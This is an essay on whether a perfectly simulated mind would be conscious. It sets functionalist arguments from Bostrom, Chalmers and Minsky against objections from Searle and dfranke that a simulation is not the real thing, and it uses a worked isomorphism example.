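# Would a perfectly simulated mind be conscious? The argument from perfect simulation and the objection that simulated carbon is not carbon

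## What a perfect simulation is and what is in dispute

The argument from perfect simulation, in the philosophy of mind, concerns whether a computer could produce experience merely by running an accurate enough simulation of a person. In the idealised case that both sides discuss, the computer tracks every physical event in someone's brain, body and surroundings without error. The flesh-and-blood person is the original, the counterpart in the computation is the simulated person, and the physical computer is the host machine. Suppose the original stubs a toe and says, "I am made of carbon and I am in pain." The simulated person then stubs a simulated toe and says the same words.

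That sentence makes one claim about carbon and another about pain. The claim about carbon looks false, or true only within the simulation, because the host machine is mostly silicon and metal and contains no human body. People who think the simulated person is conscious can accept this, provided the claim about pain is true outright and someone is really in pain. Their opponents say that calculating what a person in pain does puts no pain in the machine, just as calculating what carbon does puts no carbon there.

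### Consciousness, functionalism and physicalism

In this dispute, consciousness means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers, distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a state has when the system can use the information in it for reasoning, speech and action. A perfect simulation reproduces the pattern of access almost by definition. Information about the toe reaches the parts of the simulated brain that plan and talk, so the simulated person complains, but this leaves open whether they feel any pain.

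Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of substrate, the physical material in which the process runs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as a deliberately simple example. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to stop and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. A particular kind of nerve activity may play that role in humans. If a silicon-based state plays it in a Martian, the Martian is in pain too.

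Computational functionalism is the narrower view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a functionalist can reject this view. A biological functionalist, for example, might hold that the role of pain includes acting on hormones and setting off survival instincts, which is more than processing data. The role in the example begins with an injury and ends with a moan, and in a simulation both are simulated. A functionalist who holds that the simulated person is in pain therefore has to add that the pattern of causes is enough even without a real injury or a real moan.

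Physicalism, which is often confused with functionalism, is the view that the mental depends wholly on the physical, so that two systems alike in every physical respect must also be alike in experience. This does not settle whether the simulated person is conscious, because the host machine is physically very unlike the original's brain. Neither view implies the other. Functionalism is compatible with non-physical states that play the right roles, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Some physicalists identify each type of mental state with a type of neural state, and on the usual reading of their view, a machine without neurons cannot share human sensations, however similar its organisation.

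So a person can deny that the simulated person feels anything without believing in souls. For example, *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* assumes that materialism is true and that there is an objective fact about which physical processes have experiences. Yet it reports that its author's confidence in computational functionalism fell from about 80% to about 30%.

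### Bostrom's premise and the definition by queries

Much of the recent argument about simulated people goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2003 simulation argument, he reasons from the number of simulated people that advanced civilisations might create to the chance that we are among them. The argument works only if simulated people are conscious, so Bostrom adopts a premise from the philosophy of mind called substrate-independence, which holds that "mental states can supervene on any of a broad class of physical substrates". Mental states supervene on a physical system when they cannot change unless the system does.

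Bostrom assumes only that experience would arise if a computer copied the structure of a brain's computational processes in fine enough detail, for instance synapse by synapse. This premise need not be a necessary truth, only true in fact, and it does not imply that a program is conscious because it behaves like a human in every situation. Chemicals smaller than a synapse affect how people think and learn, which is consistent with the premise as long as they affect experience only through their influence on the computation. If experience could never differ without some difference in which synapses discharge, a simulation could leave out any detail below the level of synapses.

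dfranke (2011), in *We are not living in a simulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejected this premise even in its weakest form. Bostrom had never defined a simulator precisely, so dfranke supplied a definition. A simulator is a physical device that helps an observer derive information about the states and behaviour of a hypothetical physical system. It is perfect if it can answer any query about any point or volume of the simulated space and time, correctly according to some formal model of the laws of physics, and in a language its operator easily understands. An operator could ask which synapses are firing at noon, or how far one carbon atom in the left thumb lies from the next, and get the right answer. (Queries about the host machine, or about dealings between simulated and real things, fall outside the definition.) Substrate-independence then becomes the claim that any perfect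 simulator of a conscious being has the same qualia, or felt qualities of experience, as that being.

Here dfranke differs from the usual picture of a materialist. The post treats qualia as physical phenomena, so it argues against Bostrom that a device can't produce them just by reasoning about them.

According to dfranke, the restated claim is much weaker than anything Bostrom proposed, because a perfect simulator has information about every synapse and everything smaller. That is right about the level of detail, but the restated claim is stronger in another respect. It covers any machine that gives the right answers, however it arrives at them, while Bostrom's premise concerns machines that copy the structure of a process. One of dfranke's own examples is a universe that contains only two spheres orbiting each other under Newton's law of gravity. A formula gives the spheres' positions at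 any date, so a program can calculate perfectly where they will be in a thousand years without going through the orbit step by step. A functionalist could reject the restated claim and keep Bostrom's premise. The strongest case for the simulated person therefore needs a condition on the machine's workings as well as on its answers.

### Isomorphism in a world of three cells

Isomorphism supplies the condition. It is a one-to-one matching of the states of two systems under which each step of one corresponds to a step of the other. Let s be a state of the world, F the law that takes the world from one state to the next, M the step that the machine makes, and E the encoding that assigns a machine state to each world state. The matching is an isomorphism if, for every state s,

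E(F(s)) = M(E(s)).

The left side of the equation is the world's state after one step, encoded for the machine. The right side is the state the machine reaches when it starts from the encoded initial state and runs for one step. The equation holds when the two states are the same.

A small example world has three cells, each holding 0 or 1: a sample S, a detector D and a reporter R. A 1 in S means that the sample is carbon, a 1 in D that the detector has registered carbon, and a 1 in R that the reporter is announcing carbon. At each step, all three cells update together. S keeps its value, D takes S's previous value, and R takes D's previous value, so F turns (S, D, R) into (S, S, D). The machine has three wires in place of the cells, and E encodes each 1 as 5 volts and each 0 as 0 volts. At each step, the machine's circuitry keeps the first wire's voltage the same, sets the second wire to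 the first's previous voltage, and sets the third to the second's previous voltage.

| Step | Cell world (S, D, R) | Machine, in volts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (5, 5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 1, 1) | (5, 5, 5) |

The opening state is s = (1, 0, 0). The world's step turns it into (1, 1, 0), which E encodes as (5, 5, 0). Encoding s first gives (5, 0, 0), which the machine's step also turns into (5, 5, 0). At the next step, the world goes from (1, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 1), which E encodes as (5, 5, 5), and the machine goes from (5, 5, 0) to (5, 5, 5). In general, if the cells hold a, b and c, both routes end in (5a, 5a, 5b), so the equation holds for all eight possible states. Because the match holds for one step from every state, it holds for any number of steps.

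The match must also hold for states that never occur in the table. Suppose someone sets the detector to 1 although the sample is not carbon. The cells then go through (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0), so the false alarm ends after one announcement. The same tampering with the second wire gives (0, 5, 0), (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 0). *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) builds its account of simulated minds around the same equation, written with different letters, and requires the match to hold under such interventions as well as ordinary inputs.

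By contrast, a card might read: "Step 0: 1, 0, 0. Step 1: 1, 1, 0. From step 2 on: 1, 1, 1." Anyone holding the card can answer every query about the run it records, just as the machine can, but the card has no M. Nothing on it changes, and altering one of its digits could not cause a false alarm.

For a person, s would be the complete state of brain, body and surroundings, and F the laws of physics over some tiny interval. E would assign patterns in memory to those states, and M would be all the operations the host machine needs to complete one update. The equation keeps the same form and still has no term for material. The sample in the cell world is carbon, the first wire carries 5 volts, and water levels in three tanks would satisfy the equation just as well. Nobody supposes that three cells feel anything. In the case of a person, though, both sides can accept that a perfect simulation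 satisfies the equation and still disagree about whether pain depends on the pattern, which the encoding preserves, or on the material, which it replaces.

### Simulating, implementing and duplicating

Part of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "simulation", which has weaker and stronger senses. *Simulation Quantization* (2014) counts a device as simulating a physical system if it can approximate the system's evolution and observable quantities as accurately as needed. It also quotes Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition of what they call emulation, which requires the computer to mimic the system's "internal causal dynamics" at some suitable level of description.

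Kanai and Ma distinguish more sharply between simulating, implementing and duplicating. A machine simulates a target, in their terms, when an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the target's states. It implements a computation when its physical states change in step with the computation's states over the whole range of inputs, not just during one recorded run. It duplicates the target when it also reproduces what the target is physically made of. The card simulates the cell world because a reader interprets its digits as standing for cells. The three wires implement the rule that turns (a, b, c) into (a, a, b). An engineer would need another sample of real carbon to duplicate the cell world.

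Functionalists rely on the relation of implementation. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2012, first written in 1993), gives a widely cited definition of it. The definition requires a one-to-one mapping from the formal states of the computation to groups of physical states, with physical transitions that mirror the formal ones. By that standard, the cell world implements the rule just as much as the wires do. A functionalist can likewise say that a person's original brain and the host machine both implement the same computation, and that neither is a mere picture of the other. Philosophers disagree about how much more than a matching of states implementation requires, for example whether each state must cause the next.

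None of this shows that brains are computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* observes that programs can model rocks, rivers and planetary systems, but this does not mean that rocks and rivers compute. An opponent of functionalism can accept that a machine could simulate a brain perfectly and still hold that computing has nothing to do with why the brain feels anything.

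### Where the sides part

Computational functionalists hold that the simulated person is conscious, and feels what the original feels, because the host machine runs the same computation. Anti-functionalists hold that the right organisation is not enough, because consciousness depends on something physical that a simulation of a brain leaves out, such as the causal powers of living tissue. Kanai and Ma argue that the simulated person is conscious if consciousness consists in causal and computational organisation and the host machine itself has that organisation.

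The functionalist claim has stronger and weaker versions. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* separates a theoretical version, on which a simulation perfect down to the atom would cause the same experience as the brain, from a practical version about coarser simulations that could run on Earth in real time. Someone might also claim only that the perfectly simulated person has a similar experience, or some experience. Opponents differ too. In replies to readers, dfranke allows that a computer or a lump of coal might have qualia, and denies only that they would be human qualia. *Universe creation on a computer* (2005) goes further, arguing that a digital simulation of a physical system does not realise that system, so nobody could be inside one to have any experience.

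A reader replying to dfranke's post points out that multiplying 1234 by 5678 is a computation, so anything that carries it out has really multiplied, while Jupiter's pull on its moons does not seem to be a computation. The reader leans towards thinking that experience is like the multiplication, and expects both sides to keep trading analogies until someone can explain how a brain produces experience. Chandaria and colleagues make much the same point in terms of levels of description. A simulation preserves consciousness if consciousness depends only on the algorithm a system runs, but may leave out what matters if consciousness depends on finer physical detail.

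The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes the computational role from the "meat" that fills it, as Ma and Kanai (2026) report in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*. The two always come together in a human being, and Block argues that introspection alone cannot settle which of them is crucial to consciousness.

This dispute depends on several narrower ones. Functionalists stress that every question about what is true inside the simulated world has the same answer as in the original's world, while their opponents want to ask about the hardware, or whether a simulated fire could burn a real hand. On the opponents' account, the simulated person may feel nothing while complaining in exactly the original's words, which makes it unclear how strong such words are as evidence of feeling in anyone. If "this machine is simulating a person" is only an observer's description of some voltages, it is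 hard to see how anyone's pain could depend on it, so functionalists need to explain how it is a fact about the machine. The whole case also assumes a computer that gets the physics exactly right, which the laws of our universe may not permit.

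## The argument that a simulated person's reports are true

A functionalist could give up the simulated person's claim to be made of carbon and defend only their claim to be in pain. A bolder defence holds that both claims are true, because the simulated person is talking about their own world and describes it correctly. On this view, it would be odd if pain were the one thing they got wrong.

The version below combines ideas from several writers, who do not all accept its conclusion.

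1. A perfect simulation preserves every relation that things in the original's world have to one another.
2. A simulated spectrometer, an instrument that identifies elements by their light, therefore reads "carbon" when someone in the simulation points it at a sample of the simulated brain.
3. A person's words refer to things around them with which the words have the right causal connection. The simulated person's word "carbon" refers to whatever makes simulated spectrometers read "carbon".
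4. So "I am made of carbon" is true in the simulated person's mouth.
5. The simulated person's reports of experience have causes that match the causes of the original's reports one for one.
6. The original's reports of experience are true.
7. If the causes of two people's reports match, and one person's reports are true, the other's are true as well.
8. So the simulated person's reports of experience are true, and when they say they are in pain, they are.

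The world of three cells illustrates the part about carbon on a small scale. Suppose we read 5 volts on the machine's third wire as the announcement "carbon", and take that word to mean 5 volts on the first wire. The announcement is then true in the normal run but false in the false alarm, just as the reporter's is in the cell world. So the new meaning preserves which announcements are true and which are false in the world the machine copies, rather than making everything the machine puts out true.

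### Parent and child universes

A commenter under *We are not living in a simulation* responded in 2011 to the objection that the machine contains no carbon, just as a computer that calculates Jupiter's gravity exerts no extra pull. The commenter replaced the words "real" and "simulated" with "parent" and "child", and argued that each universe has gravity that acts only within it. A computer can simulate a black hole without falling into it, and the inhabitants of SimCity, a city-building game, don't fall into the sky when you turn your computer upside down.

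In the post, dfranke had asked where simulated gravity happens, and could see only two reasonable answers, at the simulator or nowhere. The commenter answered that the force holding one particular inhabitant of the simulated city to the ground is on Oak Street, between the park and the corporate tower. Denying that the force exists because it has no location in our universe, the commenter argued, would be as parochial as an inhabitant searching the whole city, failing to find dfranke, and concluding that dfranke does not exist.

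A perfect simulation calculates the pull of each mass on every other, so deleting the simulated Earth would make the simulated people float away. SimCity is a weaker example, as one commenter noticed, because whatever keeps its people on the ground may be no more like gravity than the magnetic boots that hold an astronaut to the outside of a shuttle.

That causal structure also answers a worry about how far the argument extends. One reader asked why, if a simulated moon has gravity of its own, the same isn't true of a moon described by a few numbers and equations on paper, or by equations that nobody has written down. The commenter who had brought up the moon replied that real things have to be causally connected. If you imagine a leprechaun throwing a ball into the air, and then imagine the ball staying up, the first thought doesn't make the ball in the second one stay up, and you haven't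 created a world without gravity. In a running simulation, however, the moon moves because of what the machine does.

The reply works well for gravity and would work as well for carbon. Özkural (2018), in *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?*, argues similarly that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could restore wetness "relative to observers in the simulation", though for observers outside there would be only simulated wetness. Pain is harder because it needs someone to feel it, whereas gravity needs only masses. The commenter who gave the moon example had at first argued that the gravity was real from the moon's point of view. When another reader objected that whether the moon had a point of view was what was in dispute, the commenter withdrew the phrase as a figure of speech. A defender of the simulated person's pain can't do the same, because without a point of view there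 is no pain.

### What "carbon" refers to

The claim that the simulated person's "carbon" refers to something in their own world draws on the work of the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* calls his central premise a causal constraint on reference, meaning that a term refers to an object only if the two are appropriately causally connected. For example, if an ant crawling over sand happens to trace a picture of Winston Churchill, few people would say that the ant has referred to Churchill.

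Putnam applied this to a brain in a vat that has always been wired to a computer that feeds it sensations. Its word "brain" has no suitable connection to the brains outside. He suggested that its words might refer to processes inside the computer, in which case many of its beliefs would be true. By the same reasoning, someone who has lived entirely inside a simulation can't be talking about our carbon. Even if the programmers had our carbon in mind, that wouldn't give the simulated person the kind of contact through which people learn words.

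Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, reaches nearly the same conclusion as Putnam but thinks Putnam's argument for it is too weak. Even if a word needs a causal connection in order to refer, it doesn't follow that any causal connection is enough. Chemists once used "phlogiston" for a substance that burning things were supposed to give off. The word was causally connected to real fires, but it referred to nothing. The causal constraint doesn't rule out that "carbon" in a simulation also refers to nothing.

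Chalmers therefore starts by supposing that physicists discover a level beneath quarks and electrons, made of bits that change according to an algorithm. They would conclude that tables exist and are ultimately made of bits, which is surprising, but no more so than quantum mechanics. He then adds two principles. The first is that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics, with some element that tracks each particle, could turn out to be that lower level. The second is that it doesn't matter what hardware carries out the computation, or whether someone built it as a simulation. If both principles are right, a person who has always lived in a simulation lives in a world whose carbon is made of bits.

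Chalmers makes the point more briefly in *Précis of Reality+*, a summary of his later book on virtual worlds. He argues that photons are whatever plays the photon role, so if we are in a simulation, where digital entities play that role, photons are digital entities. The argument relies on structuralism about physics, roughly the view that physical theories describe how things affect one another and leave open what they are in themselves. A simulated universe has the same structure as an unsimulated one, so if our physical theories would be true in the unsimulated universe, they would also be true for people in the simulated one. The isomorphism equation had no term for material, and for a structuralist it needs none, because physics has no such term either.

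This argument doesn't require simulated carbon to be carbon, and Chalmers denies that it is, at least for people outside the simulation. If somebody else is in a simulation and we aren't, then virtual hands are not hands. They are patterns of bits that really exist inside the computer, but only the other person's word "hand" refers to them. So an opponent who says in our language that simulated carbon isn't carbon is right, and the simulated person who says "I am made of carbon" is also right, because their word "carbon" refers to the simulated kind.

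Calling something a real digital object does little to show that a simulated person's pain is real pain. Beisbart (2019) argues in *Virtual Realism* that if Chalmers's realism is sound, it should also cover the simulated galaxies in scientific computer models. The astronomers' computer would then contain a real digital object, but nobody would call it a galaxy in our sense. A functionalist, however, wants to say that the simulated person's pain is pain in our sense.

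Borrowing from Chalmers raises a more serious difficulty. His argument requires the simulated processes to be connected in the right way to someone's experiences, and he says that a computer simulation with nobody connected to it is "simply a simulation". In the film *The Matrix*, from which the essay takes its name, most people have flesh brains, which supply the experiences. In the perfect simulation of a person, no brain is connected to the simulation, so the requirement is met only if the simulated person has experiences, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

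Chalmers's essay stays neutral on whether computation is enough for consciousness. (*Reality+* argues that machines can be conscious, but in a separate chapter.) The essay says that if computation is enough, people who exist only inside a simulation would have mostly true beliefs. A functionalist could drop that condition and hold that a word can refer to something even if the speaker has no experience. This would preserve the claim that a simulated person can truly say "I am made of carbon", but someone who feels nothing could also truly say it, so the truth of that sentence would be no evidence of feeling.

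### Simulated from birth or scanned last week

Which of a simulated person's beliefs are true also depends on where that person came from. Chalmers imagines that he was put into a simulation yesterday without noticing and now believes he is in a Las Vegas casino. That belief is false, because he acquired the name "Las Vegas" during his life outside the simulation, so it refers to the city there, and he is actually in a laboratory in Tucson. His belief that he was born in Sydney is still true. By contrast, someone who was created recently, along with their memories and their simulated world, would have true beliefs about their present surroundings but many false beliefs about the past.

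Suppose a laboratory scanned the original's brain last week and started a simulation from the scan. This case doesn't fit neatly under either description. The simulated person began last week in a new world, but their memories come through the scanner from someone who handled pencils and burned toast. Those memories give them a causal connection to our carbon that looks appropriate. If the word "carbon" keeps its old reference, the scanned person who says "I am made of carbon" is wrong, even though a person simulated from birth could say the same words and be right.

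After years among simulated pencils, a copied person's word "carbon" might come to refer to simulated carbon, though probably nobody could say exactly when. Until then, the argument about carbon works much better for a lifelong inhabitant of the simulation than for a recent copy, which is what anyone considering having their own brain uploaded has in mind.

### Matching causes and Minsky's argument

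The half of the argument about experience starts instead from the claim that the simulated person's reports have the same pattern of causes as ours. A commenter in the 2013 discussion *How sure are you that brain emulations would be conscious?* explains why this is hard to dismiss. If engineers set out to build something that talks as we do, they might succeed by a method quite unlike ours, and we would learn little from what it said about consciousness. But if they only tried to copy how each synapse behaves, and the copy then started talking about consciousness, it would be an extraordinary accident for that talk to have a different cause from ours.

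The commenter asks for two checks. The emulated parts of synapses must behave like biological ones as far as anyone can detect, and the emulated person must report no difference from the inside. If an emulation passed both, the commenter would stop considering the alternatives, and compares any remaining doubt to worrying that a brain made of gold might be conscious although one's own biological brain isn't. A perfect simulation that copies the brain step by step passes both checks by definition.

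Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made a related argument about honesty. As Özkural retells it, a simulated brain that worked just like a biological one would claim to be conscious, and we would have no reason to think it was lying. Liars say things they don't believe, usually for some purpose. If the original person is sincere about the toe, nothing in the simulated brain corresponds to a plan to deceive.

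This rules out lying, but people can be sincere and wrong. In anosognosia, for example, brain damage stops patients from recognising their own disability, and a patient may honestly deny being paralysed. The commenter who proposed the two checks conceded that losing consciousness might have a similar effect, but still expected the person's philosophical writing about consciousness to get much worse. An opponent may not even want to call the simulated person mistaken, because if nobody is there, nobody can be lying or wrong.

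Özkural finds Minsky's argument quite convincing but points out that experiences might mirror the brain's electrical signals and still be physically distinct from them. A simulation could then copy every signal that leads to the words "I am in pain" and leave out the pain, because the pain only accompanied the signals.

An opponent doesn't need such a theory, however. dfranke would say that pain helps cause the original person's groan, whereas the simulator calculates that a groan comes next without having any pain, just as you can predict that a ball would fall without letting go of it. Another reply in the 2013 discussion points out that matching causes don't settle the question, because copying the synapses guarantees that the same synaptic signals cause the same reports, but not that experience causes them.

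"The causes match" could mean that the cause of the simulated groan occupies the same place in the pattern as the cause of the original's groan, or that it is also the same kind of thing. The first is certainly true. The second is an open question, and it is obvious that both people's reports must be true only if the two causes are the same kind of thing. This distinction didn't matter for carbon, because the simulated person's word "carbon" could refer to whatever occupied that place in the pattern.

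### From carbon to pain

Suppose "pain" works in the same way. The simulated person's word then refers to whatever plays the role of pain in the simulation, and their report is true. But its truth requires only that something in the simulation plays that role, which an opponent can accept while denying that it hurts.

The same problem is easy to see in the three wires if we relabel the cells so that a 1 in the first stands for pain, a 1 in the second for noticing it, and a 1 in the third for saying "I am in pain". The machine hasn't changed, but 5 volts on the third wire is now a true report of pain whenever the first wire is at 5 volts, by the same reasoning that made the announcement of carbon true. Yet nobody thinks the wire is in pain. We have only made "pain" a name for a voltage. A functionalist will fairly reply that three wires do nothing like what pain does in a person, and that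 a whole simulated brain does. But then the evidence for pain is everything the simulated brain does, and the truth of its report adds nothing to that evidence.

There is also reason to doubt that "pain" works like "carbon". Suppose two simulated people are in exactly the same state, each with a stubbed toe, but one has been simulated from birth and the other was started from a scan made last week. "I am made of carbon" may be true when the first says it and false when the second does, because the first learned the word "carbon" inside the simulation and the second learned it outside. If "pain" worked the same way, the first might truly say "I am in pain" while the second said it falsely. That seems absurd, because whether either person's toe hurts shouldn't depend on where they learned the word.

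Chalmers distinguishes words like "water" and "hair", which can refer to different things for people in different surroundings, from "semantically neutral" words, which arguably mean the same for everyone. His examples of neutral words include "friend", "action" and "experience". A simulated person who says "I have experiences" therefore speaks truly only if they have experiences in our sense of the word. That doesn't make the report false. Chalmers thinks that someone living in a virtual world can truly say that they have friends and perform actions, in our sense, because they do these things in their own surroundings. For friends, he adds the condition that either the friends have minds of their own outside the simulation or computation is enough for consciousness.

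Some philosophers would instead treat "pain" as the name of a natural kind. A commenter under the blog post *Can consciousness be simulated?* compares it with "gold". We find out what "gold" refers to by looking for the property that explains the familiar features of most things we are fairly sure are gold, which turns out to be having atomic number 79. The commenter would find out what pain is in the same way. Suppose the property that explains our pains is some activity in living neurons. The simulated person's "pain" would then refer to the computed counterpart of that activity, so their reports would be true. But they would not have pain in our sense, just as a virtual hand is not a hand.

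Such a truth wouldn't be much comfort to anyone deciding whether to be uploaded. A reader in the 2013 discussion imagines someone who wants to bend spacetime by piling up enormous amounts of matter. Knowing that a simulated version of them would think it was bending spacetime wouldn't satisfy this person, because they want spacetime actually bent. In the same way, the reader wants to be conscious, not just to have a computer work out in detail what they would do if they were.

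### The functionalist answer

The functionalist can reply that this treats pain as something hidden behind its role. In the interview *Consciousness Is a Big Suitcase*, Minsky (1998) describes what happens when something pinches your toe. Your toe gets the highest priority, and getting rid of the trouble becomes your main goal. You find it hard to work on problems that take a long time, and you worry about what you aren't getting done. A critic might object that this describes how hurting affects the mind but leaves out how it feels. Minsky replies that hurting is "those cognitive changes themselves", together with our clumsy attempts to describe them. He says we imagine some further, simple essence because we can't observe most of what our brains are doing.

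If this is right, the argument can move from carbon to pain without changing what "pain" means. The simulated person's word and ours both refer to the same rearrangement of goals and attention, and the simulation contains that rearrangement. The changes Minsky describes all take place within the mind, so his account also suits a simulation better than one on which pain must begin with a real injury and end with a real moan. In *Minds Are Simply What Brains Do*, Minsky similarly says that it doesn't matter what the parts of a brain are, only what they do and what they are connected to.

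But the answer assumes that the changes in goals and attention are all there is to pain. Those changes belong to access consciousness, which was never in dispute. Functionalists think that a full enough account of access consciousness also explains feeling, and their opponents disagree. Someone who already accepts functionalism can therefore conclude that the simulated person's reports are true, but the argument gives others no new reason to accept functionalism, since premise 7 is convincing only if pain is whatever fills the role.

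Minsky thinks it is his opponents who beg the question. He complains that many philosophers believe a machine could work and behave just like a brain without being conscious. Calling this even logically possible, he argues, assumes that no materialist theory could explain experience. That is a good objection to someone who thinks feelings are non-physical. But Minsky then asks a different question, whether a machine "physically just like a person" could have none of the person's feelings. A materialist such as dfranke can say that no such machine is possible and still deny that the host machine, which is physically nothing like a person, feels anything.

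The functionalist also has to explain why preserving a brain's computation would preserve the mind, since preserving just any property would not. In a note added to *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke gives the example of a surgeon who replaces the two hemispheres of your brain with two apples. You would die, even though the number stayed the same.

One commenter answered that a replacement part has to do the same job as the original. Its internal states only need to match the original's one for one, but it also needs working connections to the nerves of the spinal column, the right chemical exchanges with the rest of the brain, and even the same use of oxygen and nutrients from the blood. The apples provide none of this, and neither does a simulation of the person's entire world, since the spine and the blood are simulated too. The commenter's standard explains why an artificial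 part might work in a living head, but a functionalist who wants to extend it to the perfect simulation has to argue that matching states are enough even when nothing in the simulation connects to a real body.

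## The argument that simulated carbon, storms and brains are not the real thing

For most things that people simulate, matching states are clearly not enough to make the simulation the real thing. A simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood, and a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used these examples to ask why anyone would expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. He argued that the same applies to pain and love. To simulate any of them, a computer needs only the right input, the right output and a program that turns one into the other. On this view, someone who thinks the simulated person is in pain has confused simulating a process with duplicating it, which means reproducing its causal powers, or what it can bring about.

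### Water pipes and pizza

Searle's paper is best known for the Chinese room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English rules for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, so Searle concludes that following a program can't be enough for understanding.

Some of Searle's early critics replied that the man in the Chinese room was following the wrong sort of program, and proposed one that simulates every neuron firing at every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered by imagining that the man works a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. When a question arrives, the man looks up which taps to turn, and after all the right "firings" a Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle thinks it absurd to say that the man and the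 pipes together understand Chinese. He adds that the man could memorise the network and do all the firings in his imagination, and still wouldn't understand a word. Searle concludes that the pipes reproduce the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's ability to produce mental states.

This part of the argument rests heavily on intuition. If the man had memorised a person's whole brain, a functionalist would say that he was now running a second mind, whose thoughts he couldn't access. Searle replies that everything in the system is inside the man, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing in the system does. But that follows only if the man would have to share any understanding the system had, which the functionalist denies.

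Searle also has an argument that doesn't depend on picturing the pipes. A program guarantees only that each state leads to the right next state. A machine's other effects, such as giving off heat or making things wet, depend on its material, so another machine could run the same program without them. Searle thinks the brain produces consciousness biologically, as lactation produces milk. If so, a machine could go through all the right states without producing consciousness. The conclusion follows, but functionalists will reject the comparison with milk, because they think experience belongs to the sequence of states rather than being a further product of it.

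The argument doesn't limit consciousness to neurons, but another system would need the relevant causal powers, whatever it was made of. Searle allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and compares this to the question of whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. When a reviewer in 1990 took him to believe that a computer couldn't be conscious because it was made of transistors, he wrote to The New York Review of Books to say that this was not his view.

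In an interview, Almond (2009) asked Searle whether a computer simulation of someone's brain, based on a scan down to the atoms or further, would be conscious. Searle answered that the level of detail makes no difference. He said that a computer could simulate the digestion of a pizza down to the last subatomic particle, and nobody would then expect it to digest a real one. He accepts that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a human and have no mental life.

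Searle also accuses his opponents of a leftover dualism. He argues that brains, like stomachs, work by transferring energy, while computation is an abstract mathematical process, so identifying the mind with a computation separates it from the physical world. The charge seems unfair, because functionalists think that a mind needs some physical system to run on, just not one particular kind. By Searle's standard, anyone who thinks that the same game of chess could continue with different pieces would be a dualist about chess.

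### Jupiter inside a computer

In *We are not living in a simulation*, dfranke acknowledges that Searle had already made much of the same argument, but uses gravity as the example instead of a storm. If the two orbiting spheres in the post's universe were each the size of Jupiter, an ordinary computer could calculate their gravitational pull to as many decimal places as its memory holds, yet it would exert no more pull than when it was switched off. If it did produce the gravity it calculated, it would crush you against its processor. To get that gravity, an engineer would have to put two enormous spheres inside the machine, and people would then stop calling it a simulator.

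This example has an advantage over the storm because the simulation of the two spheres is already perfect and still produces no gravity. Weather models are rough, so someone might suspect that a good enough one would produce real rain. The two-sphere program can use a formula to skip ahead, but a program that followed the orbit moment by moment wouldn't pull on anything either.

This is why dfranke denies that a device can produce qualia by reasoning about them. In dfranke's view, a machine needs something with the form of a human brain to experience as we do, just as it needs something shaped like a human leg to walk as we do.

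The post describes what such a machine might look like. Suppose, as Bostrom does, that experience depends on which synapses discharge. An engineer could run a simulation of the brain on a conventional computer, build a brain-shaped array of millions of tiny spark plugs, and have the computer fire them in the order it predicts for the synapses. The array would then have human-like qualia, dfranke says, but the computer would have none of them if it only calculated which plugs to fire. (dfranke suspects that spark plugs are too crude. Copying the brain particle by particle would be overkill, though, because if that much detail mattered, a change of a hundredth of a degree in the room would transform our minds.)

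One commenter noticed that the plugs send nothing back to the computer. The simulated person would therefore describe their experiences in the same words whether or not the plugs were connected, and any qualia in the plugs would have no effect on what the person said. This is awkward for dfranke, who believes that qualia have effects. In the post's example, feeling hot on a summer day makes you go back indoors, and you can explain why you went. dfranke answers that the computer can predict the effects the sparks would have had in a brain. That explains how the computer gets the words right, but the sparks still have no effect on them. In a brain, one neuron's firing helps to cause the next. In the array, each plug fires because the computer triggers it, and would fire even if its neighbour had broken. The array has the brain's shape and electrical discharges but not the causal connections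 between them, so it seems an unlikely place to find feelings that are supposed to cause things.

Another reader objected to the step from gravity to qualia. We know from observation that biological brains have qualia, but the argument depends on the much stronger claim that nothing very different from a brain can have them. dfranke defended arguing from general principles by pointing out that we can predict a banjo will fall without ever having dropped one. But we have seen many different things fall, whereas the only minds we have examined closely are in brains.

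### Multiplication and poems

Some things are still real when simulated. If a computer simulates a pocket calculator multiplying 1234 by 5678, the answer is 7,006,652, and you can use that answer like any other. The reader who thought experience might be more like multiplication than like Jupiter's gravity was making this point. Another reader in the same discussion said that a simulated brain could prove Pythagoras's theorem or design an aeroplane. The proof would be valid and the aeroplane would fly, because our idea of intelligence doesn't depend on what the thinker is made of.

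The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who opposes functionalism, grants in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that a sufficiently accurate simulation of intelligence may count as intelligence, since intelligence is broadly about what a system does. He denies that the same holds for consciousness.

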